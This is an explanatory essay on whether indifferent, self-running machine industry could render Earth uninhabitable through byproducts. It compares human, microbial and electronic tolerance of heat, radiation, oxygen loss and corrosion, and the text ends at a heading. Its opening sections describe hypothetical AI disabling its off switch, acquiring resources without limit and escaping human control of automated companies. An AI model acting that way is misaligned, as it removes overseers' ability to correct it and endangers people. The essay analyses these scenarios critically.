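# Industrial byproducts and environmental conditions that machines tolerate and life does not

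## The claim that machine industry could kill by side effect

Machines can keep working in heat, radiation, bad air and poisoned soil that kill plants, animals and people. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this that an industry with no people in charge could make Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it. The damage would come from ordinary industrial byproducts (heat, exhaust gases, dust, acid and dirty water) and from building over or digging up land. Whether this could happen depends partly on AI and partly on chemistry and engineering, and these writers have mostly dealt with the AI part.

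The AI researcher Andrew Critch states the claim in one sentence of his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that can run with no human input. At the end of the story, "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, gradually run out until people can no longer live. Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs companies automate first and how the banks respond, but he repeats this sentence each time. He thinks competition to produce would lead to the same end regardless of which company or machine took each step.

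Critch does not explain what would use these things up, and his examples differ considerably. A factory or a solar farm can stand on arable land, so machines would compete for it directly. Factories draw water for cooling and washing and return it dirty. Oxygen is different because machines do little with it except burn fuel, and the air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning coal, oil and gas at today's rate consumes roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so removing even a quarter of the oxygen would take about 7,500 years, and the fuel would run out long before then. *Humans will always have oxygen to breathe*, a 2021 op-ed in The Conversation, makes the same point in its headline, which adds that this may not be true for ocean life.

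Critch's sentence is also about people, who are only a small part of the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the parts of the air, water and soil they live in). Paving the world's farmland would starve humanity, but much other life would survive. Anyone estimating the danger therefore has to specify whether they mean the loss of humanity or the loss of the biosphere.

### Why an AI would build industry at all

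This could happen only if AI systems built a very large amount of industry. The usual reason to expect that is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because energy, materials, money and staying switched on help with nearly any goal. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once switched off. He argues that, by the same logic, machines would keep acquiring money, knowledge and computing power without limit.

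The argument for building industry works best for goals that are large or open-ended, or where more resources always add a little more certainty. Fetching one cup of coffee does not take a steel mill. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a case of the last kind, which Alexander Turner retells in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An AI with the task of proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware to raise its chance of success. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a machine with the goal of maximising the number of smiling humans, which finds that microscopic pictures of smiling humans also count. The pictures would hurt nobody, but the best way to make enough of them might be to dismantle large parts of Earth. Critch's argument does not need such a grand goal, because the companies he describes expand by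 trying to produce as much as they can in their own sectors.

Turner remarks that there is no "ill will" in Minsky's example, and this is what indifference means here. A hostile system would use resources to kill people until it had finished, whereas an indifferent system uses none either to kill them or to keep them alive. Indifferent expansion is industrial growth directed by systems that neither seek to harm life nor give weight to its survival. It does not require a malfunction, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause the outcome its designers wanted to avoid.

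Machines that are indifferent to people can kill them in two ways. They can use people, or the ground under them, as raw material, as happens at the end of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that makes paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares this to King Midas turning his loved ones to gold. In Critch's version, the machines have no use for people's atoms, and people die because the land, water or air around them has gone bad. Unlike harm from hostility, this damage goes only as far as the work happens to take it, so one can try to calculate its size.

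The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that such a machine could exist, because he thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the trouble it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell accepts that the machine may understand this, but replies that if its goal leaves out whatever people are losing, their problems are "none of its concern". That seems right for a machine with a fixed objective, the kind Russell has in mind. His argument does not show that engineers will build such machines, or that the people who write the objective will fail to account for air.

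### Tolerating damage, preferring it and being unable to avoid it

Discussions of this subject often run three claims together:

- Machines tolerate a damaged environment, so they lack a reason to prevent the damage.
- Machines prefer a damaged environment, because they work better or more cheaply in it, so they have a reason to cause the damage.
- Machine industry cannot help causing the damage, whatever the machines tolerate or prefer.

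These claims differ in what they imply about two costs. Suppose that a smelter gives off sulphur dioxide, that capturing a tonne of it costs the operator *c*, and that releasing a tonne costs the operator *h*. The operator captures the gas when *h* is greater than *c*. For a human operator, *h* includes damage to human lungs. For an indifferent machine, it includes only damage to the machine's equipment. If machines tolerate the gas, *h* is close to zero and the smelter releases it unless capture is nearly free. If machines prefer air with sulphur in it, *h* is negative, and the operator would pay up to that amount to add a tonne. The claim that damage is unavoidable is about *c*, and means that either no method of capture exists at any price or an operator that pays for capture loses out to rivals that do not.

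If machines merely tolerate the damage and could easily prevent it, a system that gave life even slight weight would do so. If they prefer the damage, the system would prevent it only if it valued life more than whatever it gained from the damage. If the damage is unavoidable, concern for life helps only as a reason to build less or to build somewhere else.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. To show that machines' tolerance of a damaged environment matters, one needs a condition in which machines run and organisms die, and some reason to think industry would produce it across whole regions, not just beside a chimney. One also has to check that the machines do not depend indirectly on living things, such as human repair crews.

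Preference is much harder to establish. Even if machines last longer in dry or oxygen-free air because they corrode less, that alone is not a reason to change the atmosphere, because the machines could be kept in sealed or filtered enclosures with their own air. A hall 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 10 metres high holds about 120 tonnes of air, and the atmosphere weighs as much as the air in some forty trillion such halls. Treating the air in the hall would almost always be cheaper. The evidence would therefore have to show that so much equipment must stand in the open, and gains so much from different air, that treating the whole planet's air costs less than building enclosures.

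Showing that the damage is unavoidable requires either a law of physics or a good argument about competition. Heat is the obvious basis for a physical argument, since nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat and no filter can remove it. That argument needs a figure for the amount of heat, because heat that is harmless from today's industry may be deadly from an industry a thousand times larger. An argument about competition has to show that careful operators lose even when precautions take few resources. One workable way of running the same industry without the damage would refute the claim that the damage is unavoidable.

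### What shared air does for human industry

The owners and workers of human industry breathe the same air as everyone else, which gives them a reason to limit some kinds of damage. That reason is easy to overstate. An owner can live upwind of the smelter, and if the harm from a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere falls equally on eight billion people, the polluter bears only one eight-billionth of it. Russell similarly criticizes the psychologist Steven Pinker for trusting the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with the risks of AI. Russell answers that this culture has produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming.

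Courts, regulators and elections provide most of the restraint on human industry by making those who cause harm bear some of it. They work because the people who suffer the harm also have power over the industry. In Critch's story, people lose that power in stages. The companies sell so much so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case against them, and by the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, the factories are too well defended and too essential to people's basic needs to shut down.

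Shared air therefore protects people poorly against ordinary pollution but fairly well against the very worst, because the people who run the factories have a strong reason to avoid damage that threatens everybody, including themselves. An industry of indifferent machines would have no such reason, but this difference appears only once the machines have stopped working for people. As long as a company's machines do what its shareholders want, the company has reason to fix a shortage of breathable air, as it would a shortage of copper. In Critch's story, too, people lose control of the companies before they lose breathable air.

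### Russell's ocean example

Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates how a plan could leave out a need as basic as breathing. People ask a future machine to reverse the ocean acidification caused by rising carbon dioxide. The machine invents a catalyst for a very fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere that restores the water's proper pH. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people asphyxiate "slowly and painfully". Russell repeated the example, with the same figure, in a World Economic Forum video interview, *What is AI?* (2022), where he also tried to fix the instruction. If the machine is told to spare the oxygen, a side effect of the reaction may poison the fish. If it is told to spare the fish too, the instruction still doesn't cover the seaweed.

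The story illustrates a general point about optimisation that Russell made in 2014 and *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. It does so when changing an omitted variable improves, however slightly, one that counts. If using more oxygen makes the catalyst work a millionth part better, and the objective doesn't penalise using oxygen, the best plan uses as much as possible. If more oxygen doesn't help, the plan need not use more. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that a highly competent machine and an imperfect statement of human preferences are enough to assure catastrophe. That goes too far, since the missing preference must also conflict with the best way to meet the stated objective.

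At sea level, losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would not cause the death within "several hours" that Russell describes in the interview. Oxygen supplies about 21 of the roughly 101 kilopascals of air pressure there, and about 16 would remain. That is what people breathe today at 2,400 metres, a little higher than Mexico City and about the thinnest air that regulators allow in an airliner cabin. Many people would feel ill for a few days. In La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, breathing would become as hard as it now is at about 5,800 metres, higher than any permanent town, and people there would have to leave or die. The loss would be a disaster, but most of humanity would survive it.

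Russell's figure of a quarter of the oxygen in the air is also far more than the reaction should need. The oceans have absorbed about 180 billion tonnes of carbon from human emissions. If the reaction used one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide it dealt with, it would consume about 0.04 per cent of the oxygen in the air, roughly one six-hundredth of Russell's figure. He does not name the reaction, so it could use more oxygen than this. His example shows that an objective can leave out something everyone needs, but it gives no reason to think that industry would use up the air.

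People who work on reversing ocean acidification begin by asking how their methods might affect living things, which Russell's machine does not consider. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts describes experiments at sea in which researchers added alkalinity to ten-litre containers of natural seawater. B.B. Cael, a biogeochemist on the project, wants to know how much they could add to the ocean before living things respond. Related work has found a problem with oxygen, though in the water and on a smaller scale. Diplomatic Courier's *risks of turning the ocean into a carbon sink* reports a June 2025 study of three proposals for storing carbon at sea: fertilising the ocean, farming seaweed and pumping up deep water. All three would consume oxygen four to ten times faster than the ocean loses it naturally. The researchers found this by checking while the methods were still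 proposals. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and would therefore ask permission before doing anything that affected the oxygen.

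## What machines and organisms can each withstand

The tolerance range of a machine or organism is the span of a condition, such as temperature or radiation, within which it keeps working. Comparing a Mars rover with an unprotected person exaggerates how much more machines can withstand than life, because an AI would run mostly on ordinary servers, which are much more delicate than rovers, and some microbes are much tougher than people.

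### Heat

Heat damages organisms easily because weak forces hold them together. A protein is a long chain folded into a working shape, and the folds depend on many weak attractions, each a few times stronger than the random jostling of molecules at room temperature. The fatty molecules of a cell membrane have no strong bonds between them and stay in place mainly because they mix badly with water. A few tens of degrees of warming can unfold the protein and make the membrane leak. The bonds between silicon atoms are about ninety times stronger than the jostling, so silicon stays solid up to 1,414 °C. Ordinary steel keeps most of its strength to about 400 °C.

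People die of heat long before most of their proteins unfold, because a resting body produces about 100 watts and has to get rid of it. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, writes the body's heat budget as

*S* = *M* ± *R* ± *C* ± *K* − *E*

where *S* is the heat the body stores, *M* the heat it produces, *R*, *C* and *K* the heat it exchanges by radiation, with moving air and with solid surfaces, and *E* the heat that evaporating sweat carries away. In air hotter than skin, sweat does nearly all the cooling, and in humid air it drips off instead of evaporating. Physiologists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is about the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. Hot skin sits at about 35 °C. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C a resting body can shed no heat and warms by roughly 1.5 °C an hour.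 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed six hours of this as the limit of human survival, a figure that *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* calls one of the most cited.

Experiments put the limit lower. Researchers at Penn State found that even young, healthy people can't keep their core temperature steady above a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. Tests of this kind raise the heat or humidity in steps until core temperature starts to climb, so they don't show what would happen over a whole day. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) first found this turning point for each of 12 volunteers, about 32.3 °C on average. They then brought the volunteers back for sessions of up to nine hours in conditions a little above and a little below it. At about 33.7 °C, core temperature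 rose continuously and would have reached the level of heat stroke within ten hours. At about 30.9 °C, it still rose, but would have taken more than a day to reach that level. The hotter session was 42 °C air at 57 per cent humidity, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*, and many of the volunteers couldn't finish it.

Twelve volunteers are too few to set a limit for all people, and the limit also depends on age and humidity. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates survivable wet-bulb temperatures of 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones. These limits fall furthest below 35 °C in hot, dry air, where people cannot sweat fast enough to use all the cooling that the air allows. In the model from *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat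 and humidity*, air at 50 °C is unsustainable at any humidity, but the test is stricter because core temperature must stay below 38 °C for six hours. *How hot is too hot for people?* applies a model in which a lightly dressed young adult doing very little in the shade reaches the limit at an air temperature of 39.5 °C and 50 per cent humidity.

Crops can fail in heat that people survive, usually at flowering. Rice sets little grain if the air is much above 35 °C while its flowers are open, and maize yields start to fall when days get hotter than about 30 °C.

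Some microbes tolerate far more heat. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* (Schulze-Makuch, Airo and Schirmack, 2017) gives the record to *Methanopyrus kandleri*, which grows at 122 °C. Microbes of this kind have extra chemical links across their proteins, tougher membrane fats and DNA that coils in the opposite direction from usual. These adaptations stop working somewhere near 150 °C, where DNA falls apart in water. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, breaks down quickly at even lower temperatures. Such microbes are also rare. Only 125 of the about 8,600 microbes in *TEMPURA*, a database of growth temperatures, belong to the most heat-loving group. *A geothermal amoeba sets a new upper temperature limit for eukaryotes* reports that the record among eukaryotes, which include all plants and animals, belongs to an amoeba that divides at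 63 °C.

Like a person, an ordinary server produces heat and must pass it to the air, but its chips can run at about 80 °C, so air at 42 °C still cools them. *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers* (2009), from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends air between 18 and 27 °C. Manufacturers test equipment over a wider range, which now reaches 45 °C for the toughest classes of server, but ASHRAE warns that a machine that passes may still become less reliable after months near the limit. A server might outlast a person by months or years in the air that overwhelmed the Ottawa volunteers, but that air is hotter than ASHRAE recommends and holds nearly three times as much water vapour.

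Silicon chips fail in strong heat because heat frees too many electrons. A transistor works by controlling a small number of electrons that engineers supply by adding impurities. The number that heat frees grows roughly as exp(−*E*/2*kT*), where *E* is the energy needed to free one electron, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. In silicon, *E* is about 1.1 electronvolts, and the density of freed electrons rises from about 10¹⁰ per cubic centimetre at room temperature to more than 10¹⁶ at 500 °C, which is comparable to the density the impurities supply. In silicon carbide, *E* is about 3.3 electronvolts, so the density at 500 °C is only about 10¹⁰, roughly the same as in silicon at room temperature.

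Neudeck, Spry and colleagues, in *Yearlong 500 °C Operational Demonstration of Up-scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits*, ran seven silicon carbide chips at NASA in ovens of ordinary air at 500 °C. Two failed, after 470 and 2,090 hours, at least one of them because cracks in its glassy top layers let in oxygen, which attacked the metal wiring beneath. The researchers stopped testing a third early to free its oven, and the other four were still running at around 10,000 hours, or more than a year. NASA's *Silicon Carbide Electronics and Sensors* describes its chips as the only ones in the world to have run stably for thousands of hours at that temperature. The chips are extremely simple. The memory chip had 195 transistors and stored 16 bits, while a leading AI chip has around a hundred billion transistors. The clock circuits ran about four times slower at 500 °C than at 25 °C.

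### Radiation

A lethal dose of radiation carries very little energy. A dose of 4 to 5 grays (Gy) kills about half of people who get no treatment. A gray is one joule per kilogram, so that dose warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree. It kills by breaking both strands of DNA, which stops cells in the bone marrow and gut from dividing as they need to. A chip has no cells that need to divide, and radiation harms it instead by slowly building up charge in its insulating layers and by flipping single bits when a particle passes through.

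*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether Google's AI chips could work in orbit. The researchers put a chip and its host server in a proton beam. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 20 Gy, and everything else still worked at 150 Gy, where the test ended. At much lower doses, the chip was already silently making errors, about one for every 0.17 Gy, or roughly 25 over a dose that would kill a person. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that rate probably acceptable for answering queries, but say its effect on training needs more study.

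If fallout gave everyone in a region a lethal dose of 5 Gy in a month, an AI chip exposed at that rate would go about four months before its memory became unreliable, based on figures from the Google test. The rest of the chip would last at least two and a half years. The chip would outlast people, but some other organisms tolerate much higher doses. Schulze-Makuch and colleagues report that the German cockroach can survive close to 1,000 Gy, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* about 15,000 and the microbe *Thermococcus gammatolerans* 30,000.

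Engineers can build chips that approach this radiation tolerance. BAE Systems rates its RAD750 processor, which runs NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, for 2,000 to 10,000 Gy, and Tech Briefs notes that silicon carbide also withstands large doses. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardening for affordable AI in orbit, because hardened chips cost more, perform worse and lag several manufacturing generations behind unhardened ones.

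In 2017 TEPCO, the owner of the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, sent a cleaning robot into the No. 2 reactor, where IBTimes UK's *Fukushima radiation levels are so high* put the radiation at up to 530 sieverts an hour. A person there would receive a lethal dose in about half a minute. The robot's camera began to fail after two hours, which at that rate means a dose of about 1,000 Gy (for gamma rays, a sievert equals a gray). The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) reports that radiation made a camera lose its picture during a trial retrieval of melted fuel in November 2024, and that some parts failed to meet their manufacturers' radiation ratings in tests. When TEPCO put a new robotic arm into the reactor in October 2026, it had removed about 0.9 grams of debris, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). Three reactors hold an estimated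 880 tonnes. Fifteen years after the accident, machines still cannot work freely there, partly because of the radiation and partly because rails and cables block the way.

### Little oxygen, or none

Machines have a much clearer advantage when oxygen runs short. Some companies lower the oxygen in server rooms and automated warehouses to prevent fires. They add nitrogen until oxygen falls from 21 to about 15 per cent of the air, at which point paper and most plastics will hardly burn. The British Library protects its robot-run book store in Yorkshire this way.

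Healthy people can still enter rooms where oxygen is kept at 15 per cent to prevent fires. A flame goes out when there is too much nitrogen relative to oxygen, because the nitrogen absorbs its heat. Lungs depend instead on the pressure of the oxygen, and 15 per cent at sea level gives the same oxygen pressure as normal air at about 2,700 metres. At around 10 per cent people start to pass out, and at 6 per cent they die within minutes. Machines that burn fuel would stop at those levels, but electric machines would keep running even with no oxygen. Many microbes in mud and in the gut would also survive without it, and oxygen poisons some of them.

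A chip can work without air. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 AI chip has trained a small language model in orbit, but lists cooling without moving air as a major obstacle to doing this on a large scale. Most machines on Earth use air as a coolant, and pure nitrogen would cool them just as well. ASHRAE lowers its maximum recommended temperature by 1 °C for every 300 metres above 1,800 metres because thin air carries away less heat.

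### Gases, salt and dust that harm machines first

Electronics can fail in polluted air that people don't notice. The standard for industrial electronics, ISA-71.04, sorts air into classes by how fast it corrodes metal. A server manual from HP gives the gas limits for G1, the mildest class: 3 parts per billion (ppb) of hydrogen sulphide, 10 of sulphur dioxide and trioxide together, 1 of chlorine and 50 of nitrogen oxides. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering lists US workplace exposure limits of 20,000 ppb for hydrogen sulphide and 5,000 ppb for sulphur dioxide, about 6,700 and 500 times the G1 limits.

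Those ratios exaggerate the difference because workers are exposed for about eight hours at a time, while servers are exposed continuously. In a 2021 chart for hydrogen sulphide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notes that more than half of people may smell the gas at 10 ppb and that no health effects are expected at 70 ppb. But its screening level for people exposed over years is about 1 ppb, which is stricter than the server limit. This level includes a wide safety margin, so exceeding it does not immediately make people ill. Some organisms are far more sensitive than people. The most sensitive lichens disappear where sulphur dioxide averages more than about 11 ppb over a winter, which is almost exactly the limit in the electronics standard.

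ASHRAE's 2009 guidelines describe two ways that sulphur ruins circuits. It turns exposed copper into copper sulphide, which creeps across the circuit board until it connects two wires that should be separate. It also turns silver into silver sulphide, which takes up more room than the silver did, so it cracks the component open and lets the gas corrode the rest. Operators measure the corrosion by leaving strips of both metals in the room for a month. ASHRAE at first accepted up to 300 ångströms (30 millionths of a millimetre) on each metal, but the limit for silver is now 200, and Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications* requires the same. Under the standard, only specially designed and packaged equipment is expected to survive in air that corrodes copper by more than 2,000 ångströms a month.

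The gas limits are a rough guide, because the damage depends on the mixture and on humidity. ASHRAE's *Controlling Data Centers’ Air Pollution, Environmental Control to Ensure Equipment, Systems Reliability* (2020) describes experiments at Syracuse University with five gases, including sulphur dioxide at 40 ppb and hydrogen sulphide at 10 ppb. At 21 °C and 50 per cent humidity, silver corroded significantly only when hydrogen sulphide was present, and copper did so only when chlorine was present. Sulphur dioxide did little harm under those conditions, even at four times the G1 limit. At 80 per cent humidity, copper corroded badly whatever the mixture. To the researchers' surprise, warming the air to 28 °C reduced the corrosion of copper, probably because less pollutant sticks to a warmer surface.

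Salt is worse, since so much industry is near the sea. ASHRAE's *Study of the Corrosion Impact on Information Technology Equipment in Data Centers* cites measurements at 59 coastal sites by Chris Muller of AAF International. Fifty of the sites had equipment failures from corrosion, and the nine without failures all used enhanced air cleaning. AAF sells air filters, and operators with a corrosion problem are more likely to ask for measurements, so the failure rate is probably lower at coastal sites in general. The better filters at every undamaged site are stronger evidence that filtration helps, but it isn't always enough. A Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam with two levels of filtration still had more corrosion than the limits allow.

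Most dust does not harm electronics while it stays dry. It can cause damage when its salts absorb enough water from the air to become wet, because wet salt conducts electricity between wires. ASHRAE therefore advises keeping relative humidity below about 60 per cent. The lower limit for life is nearly the same. Schulze-Makuch and colleagues report that no known microbe stays active below a water activity of about 0.6, which corresponds to air at 60 per cent relative humidity. In the Atacama Desert, microbes live inside lumps of salt that absorb water from the air in the same way as salty dust on a circuit board.

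These figures change the calculation for the smelter that gives off sulphur dioxide. The cost to a machine operator of releasing the gas, *h*, is slightly above zero because the gas can damage the operator's own electronics, especially in damp or already polluted air. However, filtering the air entering the server room would usually cost less than capturing the gas at the chimney, and it would not protect the lichens.

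| Condition | People | Hardiest organisms | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Penn State: wet-bulb limit about 31 °C; Meade and colleagues: about 32.3 °C | Schulze-Makuch and colleagues: microbe grows at 122 °C | ASHRAE: 18–27 °C air recommended for servers; Neudeck and colleagues: simple silicon carbide chips ran for a year at 500 °C |
| Radiation | Half die at 4–5 Gy without treatment | Schulze-Makuch and colleagues: microbe survives 30,000 Gy | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues: memory irregular from 20 Gy, other functions intact at 150 Gy; hardened processor rated for 2,000–10,000 Gy |
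| Oxygen | 15% bearable at sea level; unconsciousness near 10% | Many microbes need none | None needed |
| Moisture | Drinking water needed | Schulze-Makuch and colleagues: no activity below about 60% water activity | ASHRAE: humidity below about 60% |
| Hydrogen sulphide | EPA: smell at 10 ppb; Chemical Engineering: workplace limit 20,000 ppb | Some bacteria feed on it | HP: 3 ppb |
| Sulphur dioxide | Chemical Engineering: workplace limit 5,000 ppb | Sensitive lichens disappear at about 11 ppb | HP: 10 ppb, including trioxide |

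### Making machines and running them

Machines are made under very different conditions from those they run in. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals from a melt at more than 1,400 °C, and Neudeck and colleagues baked their silicon carbide wafers at 1,360 °C for 100 hours. A hotter planet would barely help an industry that relies on such furnaces, because warming the outside air from 15 to 25 °C saves less than one per cent of the heat needed to bring a wafer to 1,360 °C.

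Computing uses less energy in the cold. If a server has to keep its exhaust air below 45 °C, each cubic metre of air can carry away 20 degrees' worth of heat when it enters at 25 °C but only 10 when it enters at 35 °C, so the fans must move twice as much air. Fan power rises with about the cube of the flow, so the fans need roughly eight times the power. A warmer planet would therefore slightly reduce the energy a machine industry needs for its furnaces, but add more than that to the energy it needs for its computers. Lithium batteries, by contrast, work best at about room temperature, because they deliver less in the cold and wear out faster in the heat.

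Chip factories also need cleaner surroundings than any organism does. By the international cleanliness scale that ASHRAE reproduces, a data centre may have up to 3.5 million particles of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic metre of air. The air that touches silicon wafers typically has to meet class 3 or better, which allows 35. A speck harmless to the lungs can cover several transistors. The factories rinse their wafers in water that contains only parts per trillion of impurities, while good tap water contains a few hundred parts per million of dissolved minerals. No natural environment comes close to either requirement, so a chip factory has to purify its air and water even on a healthy planet. Dirtier supplies would only make this more expensive.

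### Which tolerances depend on an enclosure

An unprotected machine doesn't need oxygen and is immune to poisons that work by disrupting a biological process. Carbon monoxide kills by taking oxygen's place in the blood, and many insecticides block an enzyme that nerves need, but a server has no blood or nerves. Ordinary electronics can also tolerate somewhat more heat and radiation than people can, without special protection.

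Electronics survive sulphur gases, chlorine, salt and damp dust over the long term mainly because an enclosure keeps these substances out. A sealed or filtered room does this fairly cheaply, but strong heat and radiation pass through filters. A server in 60 °C air needs constant refrigeration, and halving the gamma rays that reach it takes roughly a centimetre of lead. The silicon carbide chips can withstand such heat without cooling, but they have only a few hundred transistors, too few to run a modern AI.

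Much industrial equipment has to stand outdoors, including solar panels, power lines, ships and excavators. It is made mostly of steel, aluminium and glass, with its electronics in small sealed boxes, so it can work in air that would soon ruin an open circuit board. Its rubber seals, plastic insulation and grease are carbon compounds, however, and fail at a few hundred degrees at most.

People can live in enclosures too, as submarine crews do for months, but they cannot easily enclose their food supply. The world's cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, or 0.2 hectares per person, and forests and oceans cover far more. A large data centre fits on a few hectares and needs clean air only inside its walls. Machines therefore have an advantage in corrosive air more because they need little clean space than because they are tough.

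## Would machines want dry or oxygen-free air?

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that self-sustaining machinery would eventually make Earth unfit for life. In Roman Yen's summary, part of the argument is that living things need oxygen and water, while artificial systems would prefer to avoid the rust these cause. Yen writes that even machines with carbon-based chips might reduce the planet's oxygen and water to protect the rest of their hardware.

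Rust is probably the best reason machines would have to change the air. It causes them losses every year, and it requires oxygen and water, which people need to live. Whether machines would change the whole atmosphere depends on how much they would save and on what else could protect the metal.

### How steel rusts

Rusting iron works like a small battery. In a film of water on the metal, iron atoms at one spot give up electrons and dissolve:

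Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

The electrons travel through the metal to another spot, where oxygen dissolved in the water takes them up:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The products combine into iron hydroxide, which reacts with more oxygen to form brown rust, FeO(OH). Ions must move through the water to complete the circuit, so removing either the oxygen or the liquid water stops this kind of rusting. Strong acid can corrode iron without oxygen because its hydrogen ions take up the electrons instead.

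Outdoors there is always enough oxygen, so how fast steel rusts depends on water. *Atmospheric corrosion* (Lyon, 2020) gives the thickness of the film of water on the metal as less than a thousandth of a millimetre in humid air and more than half a millimetre in rain. Corrosion is fastest between the two, according to *Marine Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel* (Alcántara, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2017). A thick film slows the oxygen reaching the metal, and a very thin one barely conducts electricity. Over each wet-dry cycle, 60 to 80 per cent of the damage happens while the steel is getting wet or drying out.

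Clean steel hardly rusts until relative humidity reaches about 80 per cent. The international standard for outdoor corrosion, ISO 9223, treats a surface as wet when humidity is above that level and the temperature is above freezing. Temperate climates meet both conditions for 30 to 60 per cent of the year. Salt lowers the threshold for steel, as it does for circuit boards. Table salt starts to absorb water at 78 per cent humidity, but sea salt also contains magnesium chloride, which starts at 35 per cent. To keep salty steel dry near a coast, machines would need air below about 35 per cent humidity, as in a desert.

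Chloride from the salt also attacks the metal directly. It forms iron chloride, which reacts with water to make hydrochloric acid. The acid dissolves more iron, and the dissolved iron draws in more chloride, so the corrosion accelerates. The salt particles large enough to cause this soon fall out of the air, so the effect usually fades within a few kilometres of the sea.

Sulphur dioxide goes through a similar cycle. In the water film it turns into sulphuric acid, which converts iron into iron sulphate. When the sulphate becomes rust, it releases the acid again, so a little gas can rust a lot of steel. Alcántara and colleagues report that the gas becomes much more corrosive above 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre. That is about 38 parts per billion, nearly four times the limit for the mildest class of air for electronics. Lyon gives 0.1 to 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre as typical of industrial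 areas. Machines that vented their smelters freely would therefore rust their pylons and cranes as well as damage their electronics.

Oxygen protects some metals as well as attacking others. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Atmospheric corrosion* explains that stainless steel, aluminium and titanium form compact oxide films that seal off the metal, while the layer on plain steel is permeable. If the compact film is scratched, oxygen or water quickly repairs it. The film also keeps moving parts from sticking together. In a vacuum, rubbing can permanently remove it, and the bare surfaces may then weld together, which spacecraft engineers have to design against.

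Corrosion would also continue in soil, mud and stagnant pipes under oxygen-free air, because some bacteria there use sulphate in place of oxygen. They take electrons from iron, either directly or by way of hydrogen, and produce hydrogen sulphide, which attacks the metal further. These bacteria would have more places to live on a planet without oxygen. Machines would have a reason to kill them, but pipeline operators already have the same reason and respond by dosing only the pipe with biocide.

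### What rust costs

In the middle category of the ISO standard, bare steel loses 0.025 to 0.05 millimetres in its first year. In the worst ordinary category, it loses up to 0.2 millimetres. The rust then slows further attack, and Lyon gives the total loss after *t* years as roughly proportional to *t*^0.7. Steel that loses 0.05 millimetres in the first year would lose about 0.4 millimetres from each bare face in 20 years, or 4 per cent of the thickness of a one-centimetre plate. Actual losses can easily differ from these estimates by a factor of two.

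Few owners leave steel bare. Lyon judges that paint generally offers the best protection for the money. Zinc corrodes 10 to 20 times more slowly than iron, and a typical zinc coating 0.085 millimetres thick would last about 40 years in the same air. That coating uses about 600 grams of zinc per square metre, worth around two dollars. "Weathering" steels, which contain small amounts of copper, nickel, chromium and phosphorus, rust at a third to a half of the normal rate without paint, though they don't suit the most corrosive places. Stainless steel can still pit under salty dirt unless someone washes it, while titanium cladding doesn't need washing.

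NACE International's *International Measures of Prevention, Application, and Economics of Corrosion Technologies Study* (2016) estimates that corrosion costs the world $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of world output in 2013. *From Rust to Risk* (2025), from NACE's successor, AMPP, still gives "more than $2.5 trillion", although 3.4 per cent of today's output would be about $4 trillion. Both organisations represent corrosion professionals, who might be expected to favour high estimates, but national studies by others mostly give figures between 1 and 5 per cent of output.

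Because the 3.4 per cent covers prevention as well as damage, it is roughly the most that our own industry could save if the air stopped corroding things. The real saving would be smaller, because much corrosion happens in seawater, in soil and inside pipes full of chemicals, where different air would hardly help. NACE International also estimates that existing methods, properly applied, would save 15 to 35 per cent of the cost of corrosion, and a machine industry would presumably start with those. Such an industry might have more metal outdoors than people do, and so higher corrosion costs, but they would have to be many times higher to affect the comparisons that follow.

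### Servers in dry nitrogen

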